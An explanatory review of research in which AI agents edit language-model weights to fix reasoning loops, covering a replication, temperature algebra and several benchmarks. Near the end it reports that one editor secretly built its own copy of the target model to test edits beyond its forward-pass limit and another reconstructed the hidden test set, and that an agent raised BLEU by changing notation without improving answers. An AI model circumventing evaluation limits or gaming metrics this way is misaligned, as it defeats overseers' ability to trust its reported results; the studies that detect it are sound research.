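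The unedited model got 7.9% of its answers right, although only 7.0% ended before the limit. With four answers to each of the 500 problems, that is about 158 correct answers and 140 finished ones, so at least 18 correct answers were cut off. The grader may have accepted a result that appeared in unfinished reasoning, or the model may have given its answer and then kept writing. The same happened with 25 passes, where 14.1% were right and 13.6% finished. The scores therefore depend slightly on how one grades unfinished answers, but the discrepancy is far too small to explain the jump to 48.1%.

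Kundu calls the original's grading lenient and used a stricter rule that counts only what the model writes after the end-of-thinking token. His unedited copy scored 6.7%. The other 93.3% of answers reached the limit, and every answer that finished was correct, so the score was the share of answers that finished. These were probably answers to the easier problems, so the model might not solve all 500 even if it always stopped in time.

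### Claude's repair

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task with the same model, benchmarks and sampling settings. The prompt did not mention looping, the two layers or Astra's solution. In the first practice call of each run, Claude saw that roughly nine in ten answers hit the limit, nearly all of them repeating "Wait". It responded by editing the model's output side.

In all three runs, Claude multiplied the gains of the final normalisation by a constant, 0.6 with 10 or 25 passes and 0.68 with 50. It also made "Wait" less likely and the end-of-thinking token more likely. With 50 passes, it multiplied the output layer's rows for four variants of "Wait" by 0.7, and the row for the end-of-thinking token by 1.25. Scaling a token's row scales its logit by the same factor. If "Wait" has a logit of 20 and the end-of-thinking token has 12, the new values are 14 and 15, and stopping becomes the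 more likely choice. (This works only for positive logits. Multiplying a negative one by 0.7 would raise it.)

The edit changed five rows of 1,024 numbers and 1,024 gains, for a total of 6,144 weights. With 25 passes, Claude used milder factors for "Wait", also slightly lowered two variants of "Hmm", and changed 8,192 weights. Qwen reuses its embedding table as its output layer, so these edits also shrink or enlarge the input vectors for those tokens.

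With 10 passes, a fault in Kundu's software prevented Claude from saving changes to the table, so it used the arithmetic of removing a direction. The logits of "Wait" depend mainly on two directions in the residual stream. If these are the columns of a matrix U, perpendicular and of length 1, then

W′ = W − 0.35 · UUᵀW

reduces what W writes along them by 35%. Claude applied this to the attention and MLP output matrices of layers 20 to 23, and strengthened the end-of-thinking signal in the last MLP. The edit touched 18.5 million weights, about 3,000 times as many as with 50 passes, for a similar kind of effect. The number of changed weights thus says little about how large or precise an edit is.

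Claude's edits raised the MATH-500 score to 51.4% with 10 passes, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. Kundu had decided beforehand to count the result as a replication if the gain with 50 passes was at least 20 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. The gain was 51.4 points, with an interval from 47.9 to 55.0.

The budget affected results differently in the replication. Claude did better with 10 passes than Astra did with 50, and raising Claude's budget to 50 passes added only 6.8 points on MATH-500 and no clear gain on GSM8K. Claude may have had an easier task, because Kundu's practice tool returned averaged activations, which the original post doesn't mention. Batch sizes may also have differed, since they averaged 64 problems in the original, while Kundu fixed every pass at 64 after Claude asked for 512 at a time in a pilot. As in the original, there was one run per budget.

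Claude's 50-pass edit and Astra's left almost the same share of answers at the limit, 32.7% and 33.1%, but Claude's scored ten points higher. About 85% of the finished answers were right with Claude's edit, compared with at most 72% with Astra's (its 48.1% score divided by the 66.9% of answers that finished). Removing d may have damaged the model's reasoning a little, or the two edited models may have finished different problems. The grading rule is a less likely explanation, because a more lenient rule should have helped Astra's score.

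### Why scaling the normalisation changes the temperature

Claude's change to the final normalisation has exactly the same effect as a different sampling setting. If we multiply every gain by s, the output layer receives a vector s times as long, and every logit zₜ becomes s · zₜ. At temperature T, the probability of token t is then

exp(s · zₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(s · zᵤ / T) = exp(zₜ / (T/s)) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / (T/s)),

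which is the probability that the unedited model gives at temperature T/s. Both studies sampled at 0.6. With s = 0.6, the edited model therefore behaves as if the temperature were 1.0, and with s = 0.68 as if it were 0.88. Claude described the edit in these terms itself.

The studies also used a presence penalty of b = 1.5, which the software subtracts from the logit of every token that has already appeared, before it divides by the temperature. For such a token,

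(s · zₜ − b) / T = (zₜ − b/s) / (T/s),

so the edit strengthens the penalty as well, from 1.5 to 2.5 or 2.21. This penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or a thousand times, so it doesn't build up as a loop goes on.

A third setting, top-p, helps explain why temperature matters so much here. When top-p is 0.95, the software draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. Ignoring the penalty, suppose that "Wait" has a logit 2 higher than its only competitor. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "Wait" is 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᐟ⁰·⁶), or 96.6%. This exceeds 95%, so the software discards the competitor and always draws "Wait". At a temperature of 1.0, the probability is 88.1%, so the software keeps the competitor and draws it about 12% of the time. A modest change in the logits can therefore let the model leave a loop after a few repetitions when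 it would otherwise never leave.

To separate the effect of temperature from the rest of Claude's edit, Kundu tested copies of Qwen with only the normalisation change. He ran this control as a weight edit because his sampling software doesn't accept presence penalties above 2. The table compares these copies with the full edits, in per cent. An answer counts as looping if its last 200 characters occur at least three times near the end, or if one repeated passage makes up at least a quarter of the text near the end.

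| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | At the limit | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 | 89.7 |
| Normalisation × 0.6 only | 22.1 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 76.9 | 27.7 |
| Normalisation × 0.68 only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 | 54.4 |
| Full edit, 10 passes | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 | 4.3 |
| Full edit, 25 passes | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Full edit, 50 passes | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 | 7.1 |

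The change in temperature accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, half on GSM8K and nearly all on IFEval. The changes to particular tokens add 29 to 37 points on MATH-500 and nothing measurable on IFEval. Kundu tested the token changes only on top of the new temperature. If each change makes the other more effective, testing the token changes first would give different shares.

An earlier run provides a check on the algebra. Before settling on a temperature of 0.6, Kundu tested the unedited model at 1.0, the setting its developers recommend for general text. It scored 19.6% on MATH-500, and 80.4% of its answers reached the limit. The control with s = 0.6 should behave like the unedited model at 1.0 with a stronger presence penalty, and it scored a similar 22.1%. The run at 1.0 used one answer per problem, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference could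 be chance.

Users can raise the temperature without editing the weights, so 19.6% is a fairer baseline than 7% for judging how useful the edits are. Claude's full edits and Astra's 50-pass edit still look valuable against that baseline, though Astra's scored its 48.1% at a temperature of 0.6. Astra's 10-pass and 25-pass edits scored 12.3% and 14.1%, less than a user would get by raising the temperature alone.

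Switching off thinking mode also stops the loops. In a small check with four easy problems, none of the 256 answers reached the token limit with thinking off, and the median answer had 513 tokens. With thinking on and a temperature of 1.0, 39% of answers to the same problems reached the limit. The check measured looping and speed but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model would solve MATH-500 problems as well without thinking.

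### Repeating and failing to stop

The table also shows that looping was only part of the problem. With the normalisation multiplied by 0.6, the share of looping answers fell from 89.7% to 27.7%, but 76.9% of answers still reached the token limit. About half of all answers therefore reached the limit without looping, which Kundu describes as the model rambling until it runs out of tokens.

A higher temperature gives the model more chances to leave a repeated passage, but doesn't make it much more likely to finish reasoning. Claude's changes to "Wait" and the end-of-thinking token raised that likelihood more directly. After the full edits, between 29% and 39% of answers still reached the limit, though very few of them looped. Some of the unfinished problems may need more reasoning than the limit allows, or may be too hard for the model.

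The accuracy of finished answers fell from 100% to between 77% and 85%, but the edited copies also finished problems that the unedited model never did, so the drop doesn't mean that the edits made the model worse at mathematics. Testing whether an edit did any harm would require comparing both versions on problems that both finish.

Shorter answers also save computation. Kundu's full set of tests took 6.8 hours on one graphics processor for the unedited model and 2.3 to 2.6 hours for each edited one. Claude's three runs each cost between $1.80 and $3.08 in fees.

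### A model with few loops to remove

We can write a model's score roughly as

share of answers that finish × accuracy of finished answers.

Removing an obstacle raises the first number, while a new ability should raise the second on the same problems. Either Astra's or Claude's 50-pass edit raised Qwen's first number from about 7% to about 67%. The results can be explained without assuming that the model learned any mathematics.

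Both studies tried the same task on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. In the original study, 8.5% of its answers reached the limit. If those had finished and been right as often as the others, its score would have risen by less than one point, so a large gain could have come only from better mathematics. Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.0% with 5 passes, 7.6% with 10, 7.7% with 25 and 7.0% with 50. These gains are small enough to be noise, and they don't grow steadily with the number of passes.

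In Kundu's version, Claude had 25 passes, and its final edit only changed the temperature. It multiplied the final normalisation by 0.86, which raises Gemma's temperature from 1.0 to 1.16. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 4.6% to 2.0%. The score also fell, from 9.2% to 8.3%, but the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. The unedited model scored 8.65% when sampled at a temperature of 1.16, so the edit behaved like the temperature change that the algebra predicts. Claude reported a gain of about zero.

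According to IT之家, the MIT team concluded that weight-space programming can remove an obstacle to using abilities a model already has, but can't necessarily create abilities it lacks. The team's explanation, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, is that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. This fits how skills usually seem to work in a trained network, with many weights each contributing a little.

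The control shows only that Astra and Claude didn't find a way to improve Gemma within these budgets. Another small edit might still help Gemma, and an editor might be able to add a simpler ability to some other model. Gemma also has about a third as many weights as Qwen and no thinking mode, so the two models differ in more than how often they loop. Still, the failure on Gemma makes it much harder to interpret the sixfold increase on Qwen as a sixfold improvement in mathematics.

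### Objections to the presentation

In the title of a critique that Goworek and colleagues cite, Matthew Honnibal calls the original post misleading, and he singles out the claim about Qwen. He objects that Astra didn't work from the weights alone, and the original results give this some support. Astra had all of Qwen's weights in all three sessions, but the edits worked well only in the session with the most passes.

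Goworek and colleagues also cite a post by Curtis Pyke, who writes that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Kundu's tests of the unedited model make this plausible, since it loops less at a higher temperature and leaves less for an edit to fix. But Qwen's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning benchmarks, so the setting wasn't an arbitrary choice that happened to favour Astra, and the original study used the same settings before and after the edit. The comparison is fair for that one configuration, but it doesn't measure how much the model improved in general.

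The MIT team made several of these qualifications itself and included the Gemma experiment, which limits the main claim. It also released its evaluation code, which is how Kundu discovered that his first choice of temperature didn't match the team's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about emphasis. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework for attention circuits, called the work a cool paper but thought it showed Astra doing old-fashioned interpretability research surprisingly well. His description fits the Qwen experiment, in which Astra ran a model, found a direction associated with a fault, and reduced it, as a human researcher might have done.

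Part of Claude's edit could be replaced by a sampling setting. Kundu leaves open whether such a change should count as weight-space programming and reports the two parts of the edit separately. The difference matters in practice for someone who receives only the edited file. If they follow the documentation and set the temperature to 1.0, a normalisation scaled by 0.6 will make the model behave as if the temperature were 1.67.

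### Whether either edit found the cause

Astra reduced a signal in two middle layers, 15 and 19, while Claude changed the output. Both edits lowered the share of answers that reached the limit to about a third. Since Claude's edit worked so well without touching those layers, the signal Astra found is probably not the only cause of the looping.

A loop may be a cycle of steps, each causing the next, which would explain why different interventions can stop it. The repeated text affects the model's internal state, that state raises the logit of "Wait", the software samples "Wait", and the text repeats again. Astra's edit acts on the internal state, Claude's token changes act on the logits, and a higher temperature acts on the sampling. Interrupting any step can end the loop, so a successful edit shows that the step matters, but not that the loop began there. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found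 that editing a layer could change a fact even when tracing had not located the fact there.

Claude had considered an internal edit like Astra's. It used 25 passes to examine the average difference in activations between answers that hit the limit and answers that finished. It decided not to remove this difference from the weights, because the difference might reflect harder problems or ordinary reasoning as well as looping. This concern was reasonable, and it applies to any direction found by such a comparison, including steering vectors.

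Kundu later compared this activation difference with the directions Claude had edited. The absolute cosine similarities were at most 0.06. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.03, so these are nearly orthogonal. Kundu takes this as evidence that the mechanism differs from Astra's. Low similarity doesn't show that the two mechanisms are independent, though, because later layers can turn a signal along one direction into an output along another. The difference Kundu measured may also not be the direction Astra removed.

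A few further experiments could narrow this down:

- Subtract a random direction, with changes of the same size, from the same 64 columns in each layer. If the looping also stops, Astra's direction was not special.
- Add Astra's direction to the residual stream while the unedited model is reasoning normally. If loops begin, the direction can start them as well as sustain them.
- Measure the direction just before the first repetition. If it grows only after the text has begun to repeat, it is more likely a response to the loop than its origin.
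- Apply both edits to one copy of the model. If Astra's edit already removes whatever makes "Wait" so likely, Claude's token changes should add little.

Even a direction that passed all these tests would explain only how the trained model loops, not why training made it loop. The cause lies in the training data and objective, and we may not be able to determine it from the weights alone.

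## Repeating weight edits on other models and tasks

Qwen3.5-0.8B had one obvious fault, which two editors reduced. Later in November 2026, other teams tried weight edits on stronger models, on tasks where the models had no obvious fault, and under stricter rules.

### One editor on seven benchmarks

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B on seven benchmarks. Astra ran one search for each model on each benchmark, plus two extra searches for the 0.8B model on mathematics. In each search, Astra could run up to 300 Python analyses and make up to 50 requests to the Qwen model. Each request could cover up to 512 answers, for a maximum of 25,600. Astra could not change the embedding table, the output layer or the final normalisation, or submit an edit that only multiplied a whole matrix by a constant. These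 restrictions exclude most of what Claude did to stop the looping in Kundu's replication.

The table gives scores in per cent on test questions that Astra never saw. An asterisk marks an edit that Astra tested but discarded, keeping the original weights.

| Benchmark | 0.8B, before | 0.8B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 | 37.80 | 97.70 | 97.35* |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.25 | 29.67 | 80.05 | 81.06* |
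| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 | 10.81* | 34.57 | 33.46* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17 | 35.07* | 82.89 | 82.15* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40 | 58.12 | 89.30 | 91.14 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.38 | 18.49 | 72.46 | 75.49 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

Astra was right to discard those six edits, which would have changed the test scores by −1.1 to +1.0 points, with an average change of almost exactly zero. The same searches had shown gains of 5 to 30 points on practice questions. The best result from many small batches is partly luck, and Astra usually detected this by testing its candidates on fresh questions. The doubling on SciCode is equivalent to solving one more of the 65 test problems.

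The large gains are all on the small model, which often fails to finish its answers. The edit made for mathematics also raised that model's SciBench score to 21.48%, more than the edit made for SciBench did, so both edits probably fixed a problem that the tasks share. Even the 9B model's gain on IFEval might come from finishing more often. In 1,920 practice answers, the edit reduced the number cut off at the token limit from 58 to 2, while the number of correct answers rose by only 32. But finishing doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge. One candidate edit for MedXpertQA reduced cut-off answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers fell from 1,376 to 1,356.

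The mathematics edit changed only 1,023 weights. Astra took the output-layer rows for "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", averaged them, and subtracted the average row for eight words such as "Therefore" and "Next". After including the final normalisation's gains and scaling the result to length 1, it had a direction u. It subtracted u from the output column of neuron 507 in the last layer. When that neuron has the output n, the layer now writes an extra −nu, and the logit of token t changes in proportion to

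−n (rₜ · u),

where rₜ is the token's output row multiplied by the gains. A positive n therefore makes "Wait" less likely and "Therefore" more likely. The edit obeys the ban on changing the output layer, but it acts on much the same logits as Claude's edit, one step earlier and only when neuron 507 is active.

The two extra searches on mathematics gained 5.0 and 27.3 points, compared with 29.5 for the first. Astra edited the same matrix and targeted "Wait" in all three, but the search that gained 5.0 points changed about a thousand times as many weights as the first.

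### Repair compared with reading and writing

Astra had ample opportunity to test its ideas in that study. The 42 tasks in *WeightBench* give an agent much less. A modified version of NumPy, Python's standard library for matrix arithmetic, tracks what the agent does with the weights and flags calculations that look like hidden forward passes. For a repair, the score is

G · e^(−2.23 D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c),

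where G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the drop on unrelated benchmarks, and u and c are the shares of the edit and compute budgets it used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement, causes a 10% drop elsewhere and uses half of each budget scores 0.6 · 0.80 · 0.95 · 0.95 = 0.43.

| Tasks | GPT-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash |
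|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read (10) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Repair (13) | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Recognise impossible edits (5) | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Write from scratch (6) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Compress without data (8) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The strongest agents did well at reading small networks and writing new ones, but much worse at repairing and compressing existing ones. GPT-6.1-sol's lead on repair is smaller than it looks, because the agent skipped four looping tasks on which the others mostly scored zero. Without those tasks, Opus would score about 0.46. *WeightBench* reports that repairs usually damaged the model's other abilities, but its published scores combine gain and damage, so we can't tell how many points were lost to damage.

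In the impossible tasks, the agent has to recognise that a model never learned an ability, rather than that something is blocking it. The Claude models scored at about chance. This doesn't contradict Astra's good judgement in discarding edits, because Astra could test each edit on new questions, which is easier than predicting from the weights that an edit won't work.

All of these scores are lower bounds. The audit flagged 39 of 312 runs for possible rule-breaking, and those runs count as zero because no person has reviewed them yet. Each agent had only one or two runs per task. For half of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution relies on access the agents don't have, such as the ability to fit with gradients, so a better solution exists but might be impossible to find from the weights alone.

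### Better scores and better answers

An edit can also raise a score without improving what people care about. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent had three independent runs at each task, with up to 50 scored trials per run. It could use a separate pool of training examples in any way, including to fit an edit by gradient descent. The team then checked the final edits on two hidden test sets.

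One task was to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols an answer shares with a reference answer. On the first hidden set, the edits raised it by 24–32% for second-order equations and roughly doubled it for simpler ones. Random edits of the same size in the same places had almost no effect. However, the model solved 81% of the second-order equations before the edits and 76–83% after. The agent had noticed that the reference answers put subscripts in braces, as in C_{1}, while the model wrote C_1, and had changed the model's notation. When the team made one of these edits 1.5 times as strong, BLEU on the practice problems stayed above its original value while the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

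The edits led to a real improvement on a second task, in which the model had to assign Reddit comments to one of seven emotions. Before the edits, it did no better than guessing. Afterwards, it was right in 39–45% of cases on one hidden set and 45–48% on the other. In two of the three runs, the agent trained a linear classifier on the model's final residual vectors and wrote it into the output rows for the seven emotion words. This works because a token's logit is the dot product of its output row with the final vector, and a linear classifier computes its scores the same way. Making the model always answer with one of the seven words, without the classifier, raised accuracy on the first set only to 17%. The model's vectors already contained information about emotion that its answers didn't use. But the agent had 2,100 labelled comments, so this is ordinary supervised learning with the result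 stored in a few existing weights.

The agent also had to remove as many MLP neurons as possible while keeping BLEU within 0.01 of its original value. It removed 12.5%, 15% and 22% in its three runs, and the two smaller cuts passed on both hidden sets. One of these cuts took neurons mainly from early layers and the other mainly from late ones. They shared only 86 neurons, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 4,700. Whether a neuron can be removed safely therefore depends on which others remain, so a removable neuron is not necessarily useless. Removing a whole layer and repairing the rest passed on the practice problems in two of three runs but narrowly failed on both hidden sets.

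### Writing sixteen examples into the weights

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A few pairs such as "hot, cold" are enough to make a model answer with opposites. The examples shift the residual vector at the end of the prompt by nearly the same vector v whatever the question, and researchers call v a task vector.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests whether an editor can make the examples unnecessary. Four frontier models acted as editors. They received sixteen question-and-answer pairs for each of six tasks, such as naming capitals or adding 7 to a number. They could run Qwen2.5-0.5B 50 times, on up to 64 texts each time, but could not compute gradients. Nobody told the editors about task vectors, but they recognised the idea and used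 an established name for it in 95 of 138 runs.

The smallest edits write the task vector into a few MLP neurons that were almost inactive before. A neuron in this model has two input rows, g and p, and an output column w. For an input x it writes

silu(g · x) · (p · x) · w, with silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The editor looks for a direction k such that k · x is about 1 at the end of a prompt in the test format and about 0 elsewhere. It sets both input rows to αk and the output column to v / (α · silu(α)). When k · x = 1, the scaling factors cancel and the neuron writes exactly v. With α = 10 and k · x = 0.1, it writes only about 0.7% of v. The neuron acts as a key-value memory like those ROME edits, with the prompt's format as the key and the task as the value. Each such neuron uses 3 × 896 = 2,688 weights.

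The unedited model got 0.3% of answers right without examples and 89.3% with them. Four kinds of fine-tuning on the same pairs reached 86.5% to 88.2%. These are the editors' results:

| Editor | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
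| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because fine-tuning always finishes, and Opus falls behind in that column. Gemini also needed 150 turns, since it finished only one run in six within the usual 80.

The editors also had the advantage of knowing the tasks, and they often wrote extra pairs of their own. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the sixteen given pairs, Gemini's accuracy was 85.8% and Astra's was 81.0%. When they added the editors' extra pairs to the fine-tuning data, LoRA reached 90.7%. Most of the editors' apparent lead therefore comes from what they know about the tasks, not from how they change the weights.

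The edits also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a question-and-answer format instead of the original one, accuracy with Fable's edits fell to 13%, while in-context learning still reached 89%. In another test, Skianis and Likas showed the editor four wordings and told it that they would average its score over them. The average rose from 32% to 78%, although accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five wordings that the editor hadn't seen, accuracy was only 21%. Fine-tuned models did about as badly on those, at 17–30%.

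On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini seems to clearly beat fine-tuning. Its six finished edits averaged 89.7%, while LoRA averaged 73.0% on the same tasks. A seventh edit, for rewriting phrases in camelCase, reached the turn limit at 90.9%, while LoRA scored 100%. Including it changes the averages to 89.8% and 76.9%. Most of the difference comes from three spelling tasks: counting a word's letters, naming its last letter and translating it into Pig Latin. On the other three finished tasks, Gemini averaged 95.8% and LoRA 94.2%. To count letters, Gemini worked out the answer from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and changed 7.06 billion weights, nearly the whole model. These results come from a single split of the data. On a 14B model, an edit for naming last letters scored 99% but ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text.

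Skianis and Likas conclude that in their study the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". To test the legibility, they applied only the readable part of 47 edits that contained recognisable memory neurons or changed only the output columns of existing neurons. This kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of them. In five others, all by Gemini, the readable neuron was present but the accuracy came from other changes. The working neurons respond mainly to the prompt's format. Their median activation was 6.1 on their own task and 4.0 on the other five, so someone who reads one as a detector for "antonyms" would be wrong about when it fires.

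### A model that edits itself

Fan and colleagues let an open-weight model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights, using Python and forward passes. In eight sessions under their second protocol, the model submitted three edits, and the best raised its score from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

A model that edits itself has no special access to its own weights, because it has to load and analyse them as it would any other network's. Its skill as an editor does, however, depend on the quality of the model that needs improving, which may be why the smaller versions failed. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* cites the five withdrawn sessions as a sign that agents write unreliable scripts. But withdrawing a doubtful edit can also be good judgement, as it was for Astra. Testing the withdrawn edits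 on held-out questions would help to distinguish unreliable scripts from good judgement.

### Edits guided by the shape of the activations

An editor can change a model's weights without seeing them. In *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?*, Golnari and Sanei (2026) give a language model a short summary of another model's activations and let it choose a change, then use a formula to write that change into the weights. They call this topology-aware weight baking. "Topology" here means the shape that the activation vectors form, not the weight topology.

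They run the target model on words from eight categories, such as animals and tools, and record the residual vector for each word at one layer. The summary includes purity, the average share of a word's eight nearest neighbours that belong to its own category, and two Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces and the loops that appear when nearby points are joined. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form one piece with one loop if we join points up to 1.1 apart, but four pieces and no loops if we join only points up to 0.9 apart.

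The language model that reads the summary can request up to four operations, such as stretching the space along the line between the average tool and the average vehicle. Let the columns of K be the inputs to an MLP's output matrix for a sample of tokens, and let the columns of R be the changes requested for those tokens. Ridge regression finds the weight change Δ that minimises ‖ΔK − R‖² + λ‖Δ‖², which is

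Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's formula with λI in place of the keys to be preserved, so it discourages large weight changes in general instead of protecting particular facts. With a single input of 2, a requested output change of 1 and λ = 1, the formula gives Δ = 2/5, which changes the output by 0.8. The system keeps the edit only if the change in the model's predictions stays within set limits.

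In the main comparison, Gemma-2-2B chose edits for two other small models, with three runs each. Purity rose by 0.010 to 0.029 in all six runs, measured on words and sentence frames not used in the editing. The control was a fixed rule that stretches apart the most mixed categories. Gemma's edits raised purity more than the rule did in three of the six comparisons and less in the other three, but they changed the edited model's predictions less. On one target model, a half-strength version of the rule did at least as well as Gemma on both measures, but Golnari and Sanei did not tune Gemma's edits in the same way.

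The descriptors therefore did not lead to better edits than the simple rule. Gemma did use them, since its average gain was smaller when it was given only the category information. The Betti numbers were always added alongside another descriptor, so their own contribution is unknown. It is also unclear whether higher purity is useful. Scores on three standard benchmarks didn't measurably change, while perplexity on unseen text rose 6–9%, meaning the models predicted it less well.

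Another test showed that edits can interfere with one another. Golnari and Sanei chose an edit for every layer of the original model and checked that each was acceptable by itself, but perplexity more than doubled when they applied them all at once. Editing one layer at a time avoided this, because they measured each layer again after the earlier edits had changed its inputs.

### Understanding or search

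Researchers disagree about whether an editor succeeds because it understands the network or because it tries many changes and keeps the best. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* describes a fixed procedure that compares the weights in each matrix with that matrix's typical weight and clips extreme values. The procedure then applies a few other standard repairs if needed, and reverses any repair that doesn't help on separate validation data.

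The paper compares this procedure with agents based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. In five trials on each of two deliberately corrupted networks, the procedure always succeeded, while the 27B agent succeeded in four trials on one network and three on the other. In a second comparison, the 27B model was given the same repair tools ready-made, so coding errors couldn't cause it to fail. It chose the right tools for 6 of 18 hidden faults, and the procedure did so for 15.

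These results show that some repairs don't need a language model, but the tests favour the procedure. Its designer had already done most of the diagnosis, knowing what kinds of fault to expect and building tools for them, and neither agent was a frontier model. No language model chose the paper's repair for reasoning models either, but a person had already decided that unfinished reasoning was the problem. That edit makes the end-of-thinking token more likely when the model's state resembles repetitive reasoning. With a limit of about 1,400 tokens, it raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on part of MATH-500 from 9.6% to 29.6%.

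Other comparisons also suggest that a language model contributes most before the final calculation. Koltcov and colleagues wrote a standard classifier into the output rows their agent had chosen, and it recognised emotions about as well as the agent's edits did. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that inserts task vectors the way their editors usually did. The script worked for antonyms and capitals but failed on arithmetic and did poorly on translation, averaging only 59%. The editors switched to another method when the usual one failed.

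The log of Astra's best mathematics search contains some evidence for each side. Astra tested seven other edits on the same 48 questions before it found neuron 507. The unedited model got 6 right, and the seven edits got between 1 and 10. If an edit has no effect, chance changes the number by about two, and the best of twenty such edits would get about 10. With neuron 507 edited at its final strength, the model got 20 right, so the gain wasn't just luck, although a blind search can also find real effects.

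In Hu and colleagues' controls, reversing the direction at half strength left no correct answers, and a random direction of the same length gave 10. So the direction probably matters, though one random direction is a small sample. Astra's theory that the direction separates doubt from progress was enough to choose a good direction, but not to predict the effect of changing it. When Astra later added a second edit, apparently to protect useful checking, the number of correct answers on a longer run fell from 28 to 25 or 17, depending on the strength.

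Correct predictions made before testing an edit would be stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right. The editor would write down which answers the edit will change, which it will leave alone, and what should happen if someone reverses it or moves it to another neuron. Searching for edits and keeping the ones that work gives the editor no basis for such predictions. The editor should also be able to predict the results on a second model with the same fault, and on one where the fault has a different cause.

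We also need to compare the agent with a search program that has the same number of forward passes and must also choose where to edit. Koltcov and colleagues leave this comparison open for repairs, because their classifier used locations the agent had found. They did run such a search for removing neurons in the emotion task. It removed 15.9% of neurons and passed both hidden tests, while the agent's two passing runs removed 14% and 21.4%.

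Such a comparison is fair only if the editor can't get around the limit on forward passes. Skianis and Likas found that Gemini had written its own copy of the target model's calculations and used it to test edits outside that limit. In another experiment, an open-weight editor read the task definitions and reconstructed the test set. Skianis and Likas excluded that run and restricted the later ones.

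## Why ordinary weights are hard to read, and models trained to be readable

Astra and the other editors had to test most of their changes because they couldn't tell from the weights what a change would do. One reason is that an ordinary trained weight usually serves several functions, since nothing in training rewards a network for keeping them separate. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to read ordinary weights one at a time. They either train models whose weights are easier to read or split an ordinary model's weights into new pieces.

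### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents as a direction, such as "this text is in Hebrew". A layer with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first reading is right, and a ReLU corrects the other two to 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.866) and their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, as is the case for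 many properties of text.

Suppose a neuron receives this vector and has the weights (1, 1.732). Its total input is 1 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and −2 for feature 3. The first weight contributes to all three inputs. Setting it to 0 makes the neuron ignore feature 1, but also raises the input for feature 2 from 1 to 1.5. Any edit to the weights that changes one input must change at least one other, because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0 and the three inputs therefore always add up to zero. AlphaEdit faces the same limit when it searches for directions that no preserved fact uses.

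Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on features that were often active kept only the most important ones. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

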